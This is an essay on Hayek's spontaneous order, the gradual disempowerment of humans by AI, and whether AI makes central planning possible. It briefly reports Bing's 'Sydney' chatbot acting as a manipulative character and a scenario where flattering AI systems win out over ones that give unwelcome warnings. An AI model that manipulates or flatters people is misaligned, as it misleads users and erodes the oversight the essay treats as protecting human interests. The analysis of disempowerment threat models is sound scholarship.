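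Hayek then argues against legal positivism, the view that law is whatever a legislator has laid down. He says that law is much older than legislation and that legislators get their authority from earlier ideas of justice. Lawyers were debating this in 1967, and some distinguished earlier thinkers in the spontaneous order tradition shared Hayek's view.

Hayek's evidence that these allies believed in selection is thin. He writes that Tucker, a contemporary of Smith, explained more clearly than Smith how institutions had developed through the elimination of less effective ones. But in the passage Hayek quotes, Tucker says only that self-love can be directed to serve the public interest. Tucker was also willing to have the government do some of the directing. Barry reports that Tucker wanted severe penalties for bachelors because he thought national prosperity depended on a growing population.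 Ferguson, in his famous sentence, describes how nations come upon institutions but does not say that better ones replace worse ones.

Heath takes Hayek's title to mean that some *beneficial* outcomes are neither natural nor designed. Ferguson's sentence does not describe the outcomes as beneficial. He believed in Providence but also feared that commerce would destroy public spirit, and Smith wanted schools to repair some of the harm that the division of labour did. Barry adds that Menger did not rule out using reason to judge what undesigned processes produce. In tracing his lineage, Hayek gives little room to these doubts or to Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French defender of free markets whom he admired only as a polemicist. Barry thinks Hayek treated Bastiat this way because Bastiat derived economic freedom from abstract natural rights, the kind of rationalism Hayek opposed.

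Karl Marx appears only in a footnote. The philosopher Karl Popper, following Karl Polanyi, had suggested that Marx was the first to see social theory as the study of the unintended effects of people's actions. Hayek answers that Ferguson and Smith had already expressed the idea clearly, and that Marx drew on their work. Hayek is right that they came first. But if Marx learned this kind of explanation from them, he belongs to the tradition too. He used it to argue that workers create the wealth that gives their employers power over them.

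## The view that human participation kept these orders serving people

Marx held that employers exploited their workers but also needed them. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about gradual disempowerment on the idea that this kind of need has protected people more than they realise. If AI systems supply the work and thought that economies, cultures and states now need from people, these institutions could keep running, and even prosper, while doing less and less for people. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone intending it.

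Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They claim that something keeps today's economies and governments roughly aligned in this sense, and that AI could remove it. They don't claim that these systems are just.

### Six claims

The argument has six parts:

1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, whose results shape everyone's future. These systems give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
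2. People keep the systems in line partly by influencing them on purpose, and partly because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A rich company can lobby for laws that make it richer.
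6. If several systems drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events. In the worst case they could no longer keep themselves alive.

The most disputable of these claims is that deliberate influence will weaken too. Workers can't threaten a strike at a factory that employs nobody, but a citizen's vote counts the same whether or not the citizen has a job. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments respect voters partly because they need taxes, soldiers and voluntary obedience to the law. On this view, votes would carry less weight if governments no longer needed these things from citizens.

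### Influence without trying

In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, voting and boycotts are explicit influence, while the influence people have because they are needed is implicit. A purchase can be either, depending on what the buyer intends, but people with no money can't exert either kind of influence this way.

People's implicit influence through their work is easy to overlook because no one directs it, and it works best when no one has to refuse an order. For example, a government considering whether to order its police to fire on a crowd may never give the order if it expects some of them to refuse because they come from the same towns as the protesters.

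Kulveit and colleagues say that people underestimate implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, since there is no society without human workers to use as a comparison. The nearest case they offer is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil instead of its citizens' taxes.

### How dependence works in the economy, culture and the state

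In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Consumers therefore buy most of what the economy produces, largely with their wages. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved to other work. AI can compete with people in nearly all mental work, so they may have no comparable work to move to. A firm that insists on human supervision will be slower than its rivals. A firm that hires people also has to pay for training, minimum wages and social security, while it can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. People who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to learn it, which gives firms another reason to use AI. As wages shrink, people spend less, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

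Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, customs and works of art that compete to spread. Recipes and ways of settling quarrels have spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Harmful ideologies have spread too, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. A practice could survive without being good for people, but it needed living people to carry it on. AI systems can now write, choose and pass on cultural material themselves. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the character entered the training data of later models, some of which readily imitate it. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

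States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need did much to make governments more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers had to educate people, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to give its soldiers political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. A state that taxes AI companies' profits, watches the population with AI and fights with autonomous weapons would depend far less on its citizens. It might still hold elections, but it could ignore or restrict them more easily. If AI systems also drafted the laws, citizens might not understand the rules they lived under.

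These systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both the law and people's attitudes to smoking.

### Undesigned, but no longer human

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Ferguson, Smith or Hayek. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the idea that people shape social systems, which then shape people's future. Reading their argument as a sequel to the theory of spontaneous order is therefore an interpretation, though the two fit together closely. In an economy run by AI systems, only half of Ferguson's formula would still apply, because the result might have no overall design but human action would no longer produce it.

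People would still have started the process. A manager replaces a team with an AI system because it is cheaper, and a minister does the same because another country already has. They may foresee the consequences no better than the man in Ferguson's account did when he chose to follow a leader.

The scenario is more awkward for Hayek. His argument about prices works whether an engineer or a machine holds the dispersed knowledge, but he wanted prices to serve individuals' ends, and he assumed those individuals were people.

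### A hundred units of electricity

A small market shows how prices can keep working while people lose out. Suppose a region produces 100 units of electricity a month. Households spend 80 on it and firms run by AI systems spend 20, and neither amount changes with the price. The price must then be total spending divided by the number of units, (80 + 20)/100 = 1, so households get 80 units.

Then the firms' business grows, and they spend 320. The price rises to (80 + 320)/100 = 4, and the households' 80 now buys only 20 units.

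Prices coordinate buyers and sellers equally well in both cases. All the electricity is sold, and nobody who would pay more than the market price for another unit goes without it. Households don't need to know why the price has risen before they turn down the heating, just as the cannery didn't need to know about the mine. Both outcomes are also efficient, because giving the households more electricity would leave the firms with less. An economist who looked only at how well the market coordinated people's plans would find nothing wrong.

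The result depends heavily on the fixed supply. If a high price leads someone to build more power stations, households lose less:

| Units supplied | Households spend | Firms spend | Price | Units households get | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 320 | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| 400 | 80 | 320 | 1 | 80 | 20% |
| 600 | 80 | 320 | 0.67 | 120 | 20% |

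Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic influence. When the electricity supply stays at 100, the households are heading toward absolute disempowerment. When it grows to 600, they have 50% more electricity than they started with but control only a fifth of the total.

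Although many people would happily accept 120 units and not worry about the other 480, Kulveit and colleagues think this would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards its own ends. Their more practical worry is that when households account for a small part of spending, firms have less reason to maintain the supply chains that only households use, and some necessities could become very expensive or disappear. It is also much harder to increase the amount of land than to build more power stations.

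### If people own the firms

The electricity example leaves out what the firms do with their electricity. If they use it to make medicines and films for people, it serves human ends as much as the electricity that heats homes. Even if the firms sell only to one another, their profits belong to somebody. If households owned the firms, they could spend the profits on electricity or anything else.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, develops this objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among them may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are easy to copy. Competition also doesn't force anyone to give an AI system property, since an owner can let it make money unsupervised and still keep the money.

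This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose its purchasing power, but a much weaker one when applied to people who own nothing. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022 and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and well over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their homes, and Trammell expects an ordinary house to gain little value from automation. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them.

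If one household in ten owned all the firms in the electricity example, the other nine would still be short of electricity, whether the firms were serving the tenth household or nobody. The critique accepts that AI could greatly concentrate economic power in a few people's hands, so it agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that most people could lose their influence. It disagrees about whether the owners will lose theirs too.

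Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that owning capital probably won't keep humans in power. When the Industrial Revolution began, the landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics. It lost its dominance over the next one or two centuries because the growth was in factories and railways, and most of the gains went to newcomers. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to new entrants in each round of investment, they keep 0.99ⁿ of it after *n* rounds, which is less than half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks the real losses have been much faster, with probably less than half of new value going to established owners.

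The calculation assumes that no wealth returns from AI systems to people. Suppose instead that in each round a fraction *a* of what people own passes to AI systems, and a fraction *b* of what AI systems own returns to people through taxes or trade. People's share then settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). If both fractions are 1%, people end up with half of everything, and if *b* is 4% instead, they end up with four-fifths. The law can affect both fractions. Unlike the factory owners who displaced the aristocracy, AI systems can own property in their own names only if people let them. Beren concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to create fully independent AI agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, people who want to do harm, or a slow increase in autonomy.

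Beren argues that AI managers could leave people as the legal owners of businesses they no longer control, without any change in property law. Shareholders usually know far less about a company than its managers do, and they have little say in its daily decisions. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow than human ones. The owners might still receive dividends, and Beren expects most people to live better than they do now, at least for a long transitional period.

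If every owner had an AI system that reliably did what the owner wanted, ignorance of the details would matter less. According to the critique on the Alignment Forum, it may even be a mistake not to hand decisions to such systems, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. This objection has some merit, because an agent that buys a family's electricity takes over a decision but may still act on the family's wants, so the market would still receive human inputs. Critics have long doubted that consumers' wants are entirely their own, but an agent could at least act on those wants as they are.

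How well AI systems represent people is therefore crucial, and poor representation may become a problem before these systems act independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that unassisted workers will first have to compete with people working with AI assistants. If the assisted workers are more productive, but their work reflects different values than it would have without the assistant, a growing share of economic and cultural work will drift away from human values while people are still taking part in it.

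The critic also doubts that the most powerful people would let themselves lose control. Only a few companies and countries lead in AI, and their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen and then agree to prevent it. The critic then tries to construct a scenario in which they fail. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that give unwelcome warnings, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Eventually most resources go to purposes that nobody values. The critic finds this more convincing than expected, but guesses that the loss of all human power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

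### Slavery and war

The claim that human participation kept past societies serving people may seem naive, because those societies produced slavery, conquest and genocide even though people did nearly all the work and made nearly all the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge these atrocities. They reply that even the worst systems relied on people, which left people some influence, and that systems which could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this view, participation limited how bad a society could become but did not make it good.

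That limit was very low for some people. Sparta depended on the helots for food, yet kept them enslaved for centuries. On Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for much of the eighteenth century, and the owners bought more captives to replace the dead. They needed enslaved workers, but did not need any particular one to survive. Dependence on these people's labor was also the reason for enslaving them. Someone who can get sugar from a machine has less reason to force anyone to cut cane, so AI could remove a motive for oppression as well as a protection against it.

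Being needed helps people mainly when they can withhold what others need from them. Soldiers can refuse an order and workers can strike, though they may suffer badly for it. The helots had so little of this power that being indispensable did them little good, although the Spartans lived in fear of a revolt. Smith's craftsman was in a better position because he had a thousand customers and didn't depend on any one of them.

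So the history supports the claim that many people have relied on their usefulness to bargain for higher wages, legal rights and the vote, but not a general rule that societies serve the people they depend on. The argument about AI needs only the first claim, because people whose work nobody needs can't bargain with it. Past cruelty does not make losing this bargaining power less serious, and it gives some idea of how powerful people may treat those who have nothing to bargain with.

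### Taxes, votes and resistance

A government could also give people back the purchasing power they lose. In the electricity market with 100 units, it could take half of the firms' 320 and give it to households, leaving households with 240 to spend and firms with 160. The price would still be 4, so households would get 60 units instead of 20. To restore their original 80 units, the government would have to take three-quarters of the firms' 320.

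*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that people could easily tax the income of AI systems at more than 50%. So that people don't have to rely on new payments every year, the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Trammell thinks extreme inequality is almost unavoidable without a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on income from capital, unless the rich become unusually generous.

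Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem to the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative. If citizens instead live on government payments, they depend on a government that no longer needs them. A family whose electricity depends on an annual vote is in a weaker position than one whose employer can't do without its work. Giving people their own capital would help, but a government strong enough to do that might also be able to take it away.

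The evidence from rentier states is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil revenue to pay for public services and jobs. Those two countries are better evidence that a state can provide for its citizens without giving them much power. Norway also receives a great deal of oil money and has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil. Norway's case fits the paper's main recommendation, to tax AI before governments lose their reason to do so.

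According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study that discusses the "A-corp", a proposed entity for AI agents, politics will provide the main protection because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That answers the worry about purchases better than the worry about the state, because Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will still influence governments that no longer need voters. They want laws that require human oversight of important decisions and limit what AI systems may own, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that did not, so the laws would need international agreement.

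Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. It assumes that people would move towards disaster without serious opposition, although technological change has often provoked conflict. People also act on their expectations. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. In the same way, fear of losing their jobs could lead people to organise against AI long before it replaced them. Jedlička calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity, because the expectation of advanced AI would cause it, whether or not the AI had arrived.

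This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. That is a reason to expect a struggle, but it doesn't show who would win. Reactions to particular harms produced Britain's factory laws, and similar reactions to AI could together have a large effect.

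Resistance is likely to work better early, while people still have the power to defend themselves. Ferguson thought they needed that power to recover from apathy. The critique on the Alignment Forum recommends dealing with gradual disempowerment as it emerges, because people will understand it better by then and will have AI to help them. This advice makes sense if the early signs are clear, but it is risky if the economy is booming and people feel better off until they have little left to bargain with.

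### How much work people have handed over

Surveys from 2026 show that many Americans use AI at work, but usually for a small part of it. As of August, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in an earlier Gallup survey, 47% of employees said their organisation had introduced AI tools, and people who used AI did so most often for writing, research and solving problems.

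In a separate national survey, 45.2% of employed adults said they used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% the previous November (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*). This use accounted for 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2%. If everyone worked 40 hours a week, 6.3% would average about two and a half hours per worker.

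These figures do not measure how many decisions people have handed over. An employee who asks for a draft letter and rewrites it counts as a user, and so does one who accepts whatever the system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. A survey of employees is poorly suited to this because when an AI system places an order by itself, there may be no employee to report using it.

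## The view that AI makes central direction possible

When AI systems take over decisions from workers and shopkeepers, those decisions may end up being made at a head office or a ministry. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could make good use of the knowledge spread among a society's members. Some now think AI makes this possible, so that people could choose how an economy turns out instead of finding out afterwards.

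### Lange's computer

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange proposed a planning board that would find prices by watching its stocks of goods. Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations behind the prices of a whole economy. Lange came to think that computers had settled whether planners could do this. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, he answered that a computer would solve the equations in less than a second.

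Each equation sets the amount of a good that people want equal to the amount available, and the unknowns are the prices. A market solves these equations by trial and error. Lange called it "a computing device of the preelectronic age", and not a very good one. If pigs are expensive this year, farmers breed more of them, the price collapses when those pigs reach the market, farmers cut back, and pigs become expensive again. A computer can try wrong prices without causing farmers to breed too many or too few pigs.

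Lange wanted to keep markets for consumer goods, which socialist countries already had. He admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he thought these markets would still have to confirm whatever a computer forecast. But he wanted to take long-term investment out of the market, because today's prices reflect current incomes, techniques and wants, and investment changes all three. People did not want television sets, for example, until there was a television industry. Planners would instead choose an aim, such as the greatest rise in national income over some period. A computer would then calculate "shadow prices", the values that machines and materials would have in a plan that achieved that aim.

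The essay explains how to solve the equations but not how planners would get the numbers to put in them. A computer could have allocated the tin in an instant, but only after somebody had found out that the cannery would pay 22 and the organ builder 27.

Nobody tested the idea on a whole economy. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the Soviet authorities refused to fund a national computer network that Victor Glushkov proposed in 1962, and the 1973 coup ended a Chilean project that relied on telex machines. AI has revived the hope. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planned economies would grow over the next three decades, because data might let people find the invisible hand (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible*, 2023). The legal scholar Feng Xiang goes further and calls AI the first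 real alternative to market signals (quoted in Robson and Tosi, *AI and Political Economy*).

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was much less enthusiastic in a June 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He called "AI socialism" an interesting thought experiment but a superficial criticism of Hayek, who cared about how people create information as well as how they process it. Acemoglu also doubted that better calculation would make rulers kinder. Stalin did not lack information during the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians. He used what he had to take as much grain from the region as he could.

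Acemoglu worried more about private companies. Hayek expected markets to leave knowledge and decisions with many people. But Google and Microsoft, which Acemoglu then saw as the leaders in AI, were businesses built on collecting information. He could also imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. He concluded that governments may need to regulate AI to keep decisions decentralised, although people have usually cited Hayek to argue against regulation.

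### Two cafés and a head office

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig made a more exact case for centralisation in September 2025. They ask how AI that could do all human mental work would change who should hold decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how an asset or a person's work is used. Their model comes from a theory of the firm that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from 1986 onwards.

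In one hypothetical example, two café managers and their chain's head office first agree who will own the cafés. Each then makes an investment that no contract can fully specify, such as a manager spending her evenings learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each participant the average of what they would add by joining the business, taken over every possible order in which the three could join one at a time.

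A manager pays the whole cost of her effort but receives only part of what it earns, so she does less than would be best for the three of them together. The better form of ownership is the one that does more to correct this. It depends on two quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's effort is worth twice as much when head office runs both cafés together as when it has only hers.
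- α (alpha) is what a manager can achieve alone. If α is 0.2, her effort is worth a fifth as much without head office as with it.

Suppose a manager's extra effort adds 60 to what she and head office could earn from her café. With α at 0.2, it would add 12 if she worked alone. In one of the six possible joining orders, she joins when only head office is there. In three, she joins before head office. In the other two, she joins last, and her effort then adds the same amount whoever owns the cafés.

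If she owns her café, the parts of her reward that depend on ownership come to 60/6 + 12/2 = 16. If head office owns both cafés, her effort adds nothing when she is alone, but it adds 60λ when she joins head office, so these parts come to 60λ/6 = 10λ. Central ownership gives her more reason to make an effort if 10λ is greater than 16, which means that λ must be greater than 1.6. For any value of α, the condition is

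λ > 1 + 3α.

Head office always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership produces more in total. It may also produce more below the threshold. If λ is 1.5, for example, the managers do less under central ownership, but head office does more, and its extra effort may be worth more than the effort the managers withhold.

So far, anyone who owned a café could use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's objection by assuming that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, which she cannot pass on. When she works with head office alone, they cannot use the second café because they lack the other manager's knowledge. They therefore gain nothing from coordination, and her reward under central ownership is 10 instead of 10λ, compared with 16 if she owns the café. Head office has the same incentives either way, so the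 managers should own their cafés, however large λ is.

AI changes this result if it can turn the manager's knowledge into something head office can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems can read old paper records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts, and find sales patterns that shopkeepers had missed. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now learn this from checkout data. Once the knowledge is transferable, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. If λ is 2, central ownership gives the manager 20, while owning the café still gives her 16.

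Head office must also be able to handle all this knowledge. Suppose there are N similar managers and head office can process only K of their cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is then better if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the expression in the larger brackets is about 1.24. If head office can process five cafés, λ has to be above 2.49, so coordination must make effort about two and a half times as valuable. If AI lets it process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may be worthwhile at lower values of λ. The condition compares the managers' total incentives, but the managers whose cafés head office can't process have less reason to make an effort than before.

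The threshold depends on the ratio of N to K, and AI may raise both. If K rises from 5 to 10 while the chain grows from ten cafés to twenty, the threshold is 2.44, hardly lower than at the start. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge a similar problem when they write that machines may increase the number of situations somebody has to consider.

A more serious limitation is that the model has no market. The managers can deal with head office but not with each other, so one who has too much flour can't sell it to one who has run out. "Decentralised" here describes something like a franchise, in which head office still takes part. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that a centre saves on communication, because ten cafés need only ten links to head office but ninety to one another, counting each direction separately. But Hayek's buyers of tin did not need ninety links either, since they could all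 look at the same price. The model gives good reasons why AI might enlarge firms, but it does not compare a planner with a price system.

### What happened in retailing

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to promote, when to hand out free samples and whether to call in extra staff. The system based these instructions on forecasts of how many customers would come in. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

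Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. In 1987 it began linking its stores by satellite to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where managers could then see each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that wrote each store's orders automatically and shared sales data with suppliers. Managers in Bentonville decided what every store would stock.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect such cases with the decline of small shops. Single-store retailers accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's measure, the four largest firms' share of retailing has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms outside retailing that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow, mostly in sales rather than in number of employees.

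Most of this happened before current AI existed, so it is evidence about earlier technologies such as satellites and databases. It is also indirect, because a chain may grow by buying more cheaply than a corner shop, whether or not it lets its managers decide what to stock. Much of the rise in national concentration since 1990 came from chains opening in new places, which could leave a town with more competing shops than before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention one experiment with a recent AI system, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model made some very bad choices and failed to make a profit, though they expect later versions to do much better.

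The evidence also concerns firms, not whole economies. Some socialist writers infer from companies like Walmart that planning can work on any scale, as in the book *The People's Republic of Walmart*. But Walmart buys its goods at prices that competition among suppliers helps to set, and its customers can go elsewhere if it stocks the wrong things. An authority that owned every factory would have no such prices to guide it, as Mises had objected. *Economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper, claims that AI does not make central planning viable even inside a firm, because it cannot solve the knowledge problem. This claim is hard to reconcile with the example of Mrs. Fields, where a computer planned the day's baking.

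### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that faster computers solve the wrong problem. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela 2023) argues that the new proposals restate Lange's. It holds that they all treat economic calculation as computing data, when the knowledge it needs emerges only as people exchange property. *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère 2026) adds that prices are outputs of trading, so a planner who ended trading would have no new prices to feed into the machine.

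Hayek had made a related point about Lange's equations in a 1982 article quoted in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024). An economist may assume for the sake of a theory that certain facts exist, but that does not mean a planner knows them. Anyone who claims that the planner does must explain how the planner would find them out.

In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that no amount of data about what people said they wanted would have led to it, since people came to want a Walkman partly because it existed. Lange had said much the same about television sets but concluded that planners should decide which new industries to build.

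Planners and entrepreneurs are both guessing in such cases. Morita overruled his own colleagues, so the decision to make the Walkman came from the top of an organisation. The advantage of competition is that a rival could still have made a Walkman if Sony's management had followed the surveys.

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the same school, distinguished having information from noticing how to use it. In his example, a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then realizes it is just a clear container of marbles that she could have made at home for less than a dollar. She already had all the facts but had not thought of making one. Boettke and colleagues argue that central planning uses less knowledge because fewer people can notice such opportunities and act on them. They add that firms will have AI too, so many firms with good computers would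 still know more together than one planning board with a very good one.

This argument is strong against a ministry with one enormous computer, but weaker against one that runs a million copies of an AI system, each looking for opportunities in a different street. Somebody would still have to decide which proposals to fund. If the ministry gave each copy a budget and kept the copies that made a profit, it would have recreated much of the market, but with a single owner.

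Tacit knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle to central direction. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and the Cosmos Institute essay concedes that cars now drive themselves. Its own example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds to his posture and the rhythm of his speech but couldn't list the signs. A model could learn only from what somebody had chosen to record, which might leave out the handshake even if it included the words.

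The example is weaker than it looks, because banks eventually learn which borrowers repay and can check a model's predictions against the results. Lenders have long used statistical scores for ordinary loans. The manager's advantage is greatest where the situation is new or the result is hard to measure.

Planners also may not need to know everything. Samothrakis, an advocate of AI planning, argued in 2021 that most people share their top priorities, such as food, shelter and electricity, and that these change slowly enough for machine learning to forecast demand. Boettke and colleagues answer that people who all want shelter may still disagree about whether to spend their money on a larger house, a larger garden or a dishwasher. They are right, but Samothrakis still has a reasonable case for electricity, which everyone uses in the same form. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and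 the Socialist Calculation Debate*, also reject the view that advances in computing make no difference to planning. Those advances can help planners supply familiar goods, even if they do not help them discover new kinds of products, as the Walkman once was.

### Why people might not tell the planner

Even existing knowledge may not reach the centre, because people can have good reasons to withhold it. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year about 32 teachers submit their preferences for courses and times, and somebody with a spreadsheet finds the best timetable in a couple of hours. Fernández-Villaverde might not mind teaching a large course on a fashionable new topic, and students would benefit. But he would get nothing for the extra work,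 so he asks for a small class on an old subject.

The department could instead ask teachers to name a price for each course and assign the courses accordingly, somewhat as Lange proposed for factories. But a teacher who disliked a course would ask for more whenever he believed that his colleagues disliked it too. A faster computer would still produce the wrong timetable, because it would be working from these inflated prices. Fernández-Villaverde doubts that more data would help, since a teacher's effort and ability would stay hidden.

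He is probably right about teaching, but planners can sometimes watch people instead of asking them. Walmart can tell from its sales whether customers like peppermint ice cream. AI makes such watching easier, though a planner who relied on it would need to observe people's lives in a detail that many of them would hate. The problem of hidden motives also exists in every large organisation, as Fernández-Villaverde says, and big firms have grown in spite of it.

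His other objection is harder to answer. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people behave differently when the rules change, so records of how they behaved under the old rules can mislead anyone who plans new ones. An airline can learn from past sales how many passengers will buy a business-class ticket at each price. Some of those who don't buy one are frequent flyers hoping for a free upgrade. If the airline changes its upgrade rules, these passengers will respond differently to the same prices, and the airline cannot tell from the old records by how much.

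A planner who replaced markets would change far more rules at once. Amazon can test a new web page on a few customers, but a government cannot first test its plan on a separate economy. Fernández-Villaverde counted 292 quarterly figures for American output between 1947 and 2019, many from a time when the economy worked quite differently. Better AI may get more out of those figures, but it cannot increase the number of past quarters.

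### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss three forces that might work against centralisation. One is that people may stay better than AI at some things, such as reading a face or diagnosing a rare disease with few past cases to learn from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that AI will need fewer examples as it improves, so this advantage will shrink to ever rarer cases.

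Even if AI made all the decisions, it might not make them in one place. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth, and trading programs gain by being close to the exchange. Neither machines nor people can write contracts that cover every situation, so a local AI agent may need authority to deal with surprises. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that communication keeps getting faster, and cite studies from 2025 in which a single AI agent often did as well as a group. Those studies compared ways of completing a task, so they are weak evidence about how to run an economy.

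People may also refuse to centralise. Competition law can stop mergers, privacy law can keep data separate, and many people will want a human judge to pass sentence however good the software is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that such choices limit centralisation even where it would be more efficient. They still expect significantly more centralisation overall, but not a steady increase, because local decisions are especially useful in times of turbulence and innovation.

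That last concession grants much of Hayek's case, because he thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and AI is likely to bring a great deal of change. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer the claim that knowledge is scattered and much of the claim that it is tacit. They say less about knowledge that competition creates, since the value of each investment is already fixed in their model and nobody has to discover it. They observe that AI can itself produce knowledge, for example about the shapes of proteins, but those shapes already existed, unlike the demand for the Walkman, which depended on somebody making one.

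### Who would do the steering

If central direction worked, whoever ran it would have the power over outcomes that Ferguson thought nobody had. They could use it to do some good, such as getting lamps to villagers who cannot pay for them.

But few people would do the steering. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek said that in an organisation only the managers' knowledge has any effect, and everyone has to serve a single ranking of aims. A market can use what all its participants know and serve their many conflicting purposes. AI may overcome the limit on knowledge, if head office can learn what the café manager knows, but everyone would still have to serve a single ranking of aims. Lange's planners had to choose an aim before the computer could start. Even with data on what everybody wanted, a computer would need a rule for weighing one person's wants against another's, and whoever chose that rule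 would be doing the steering.

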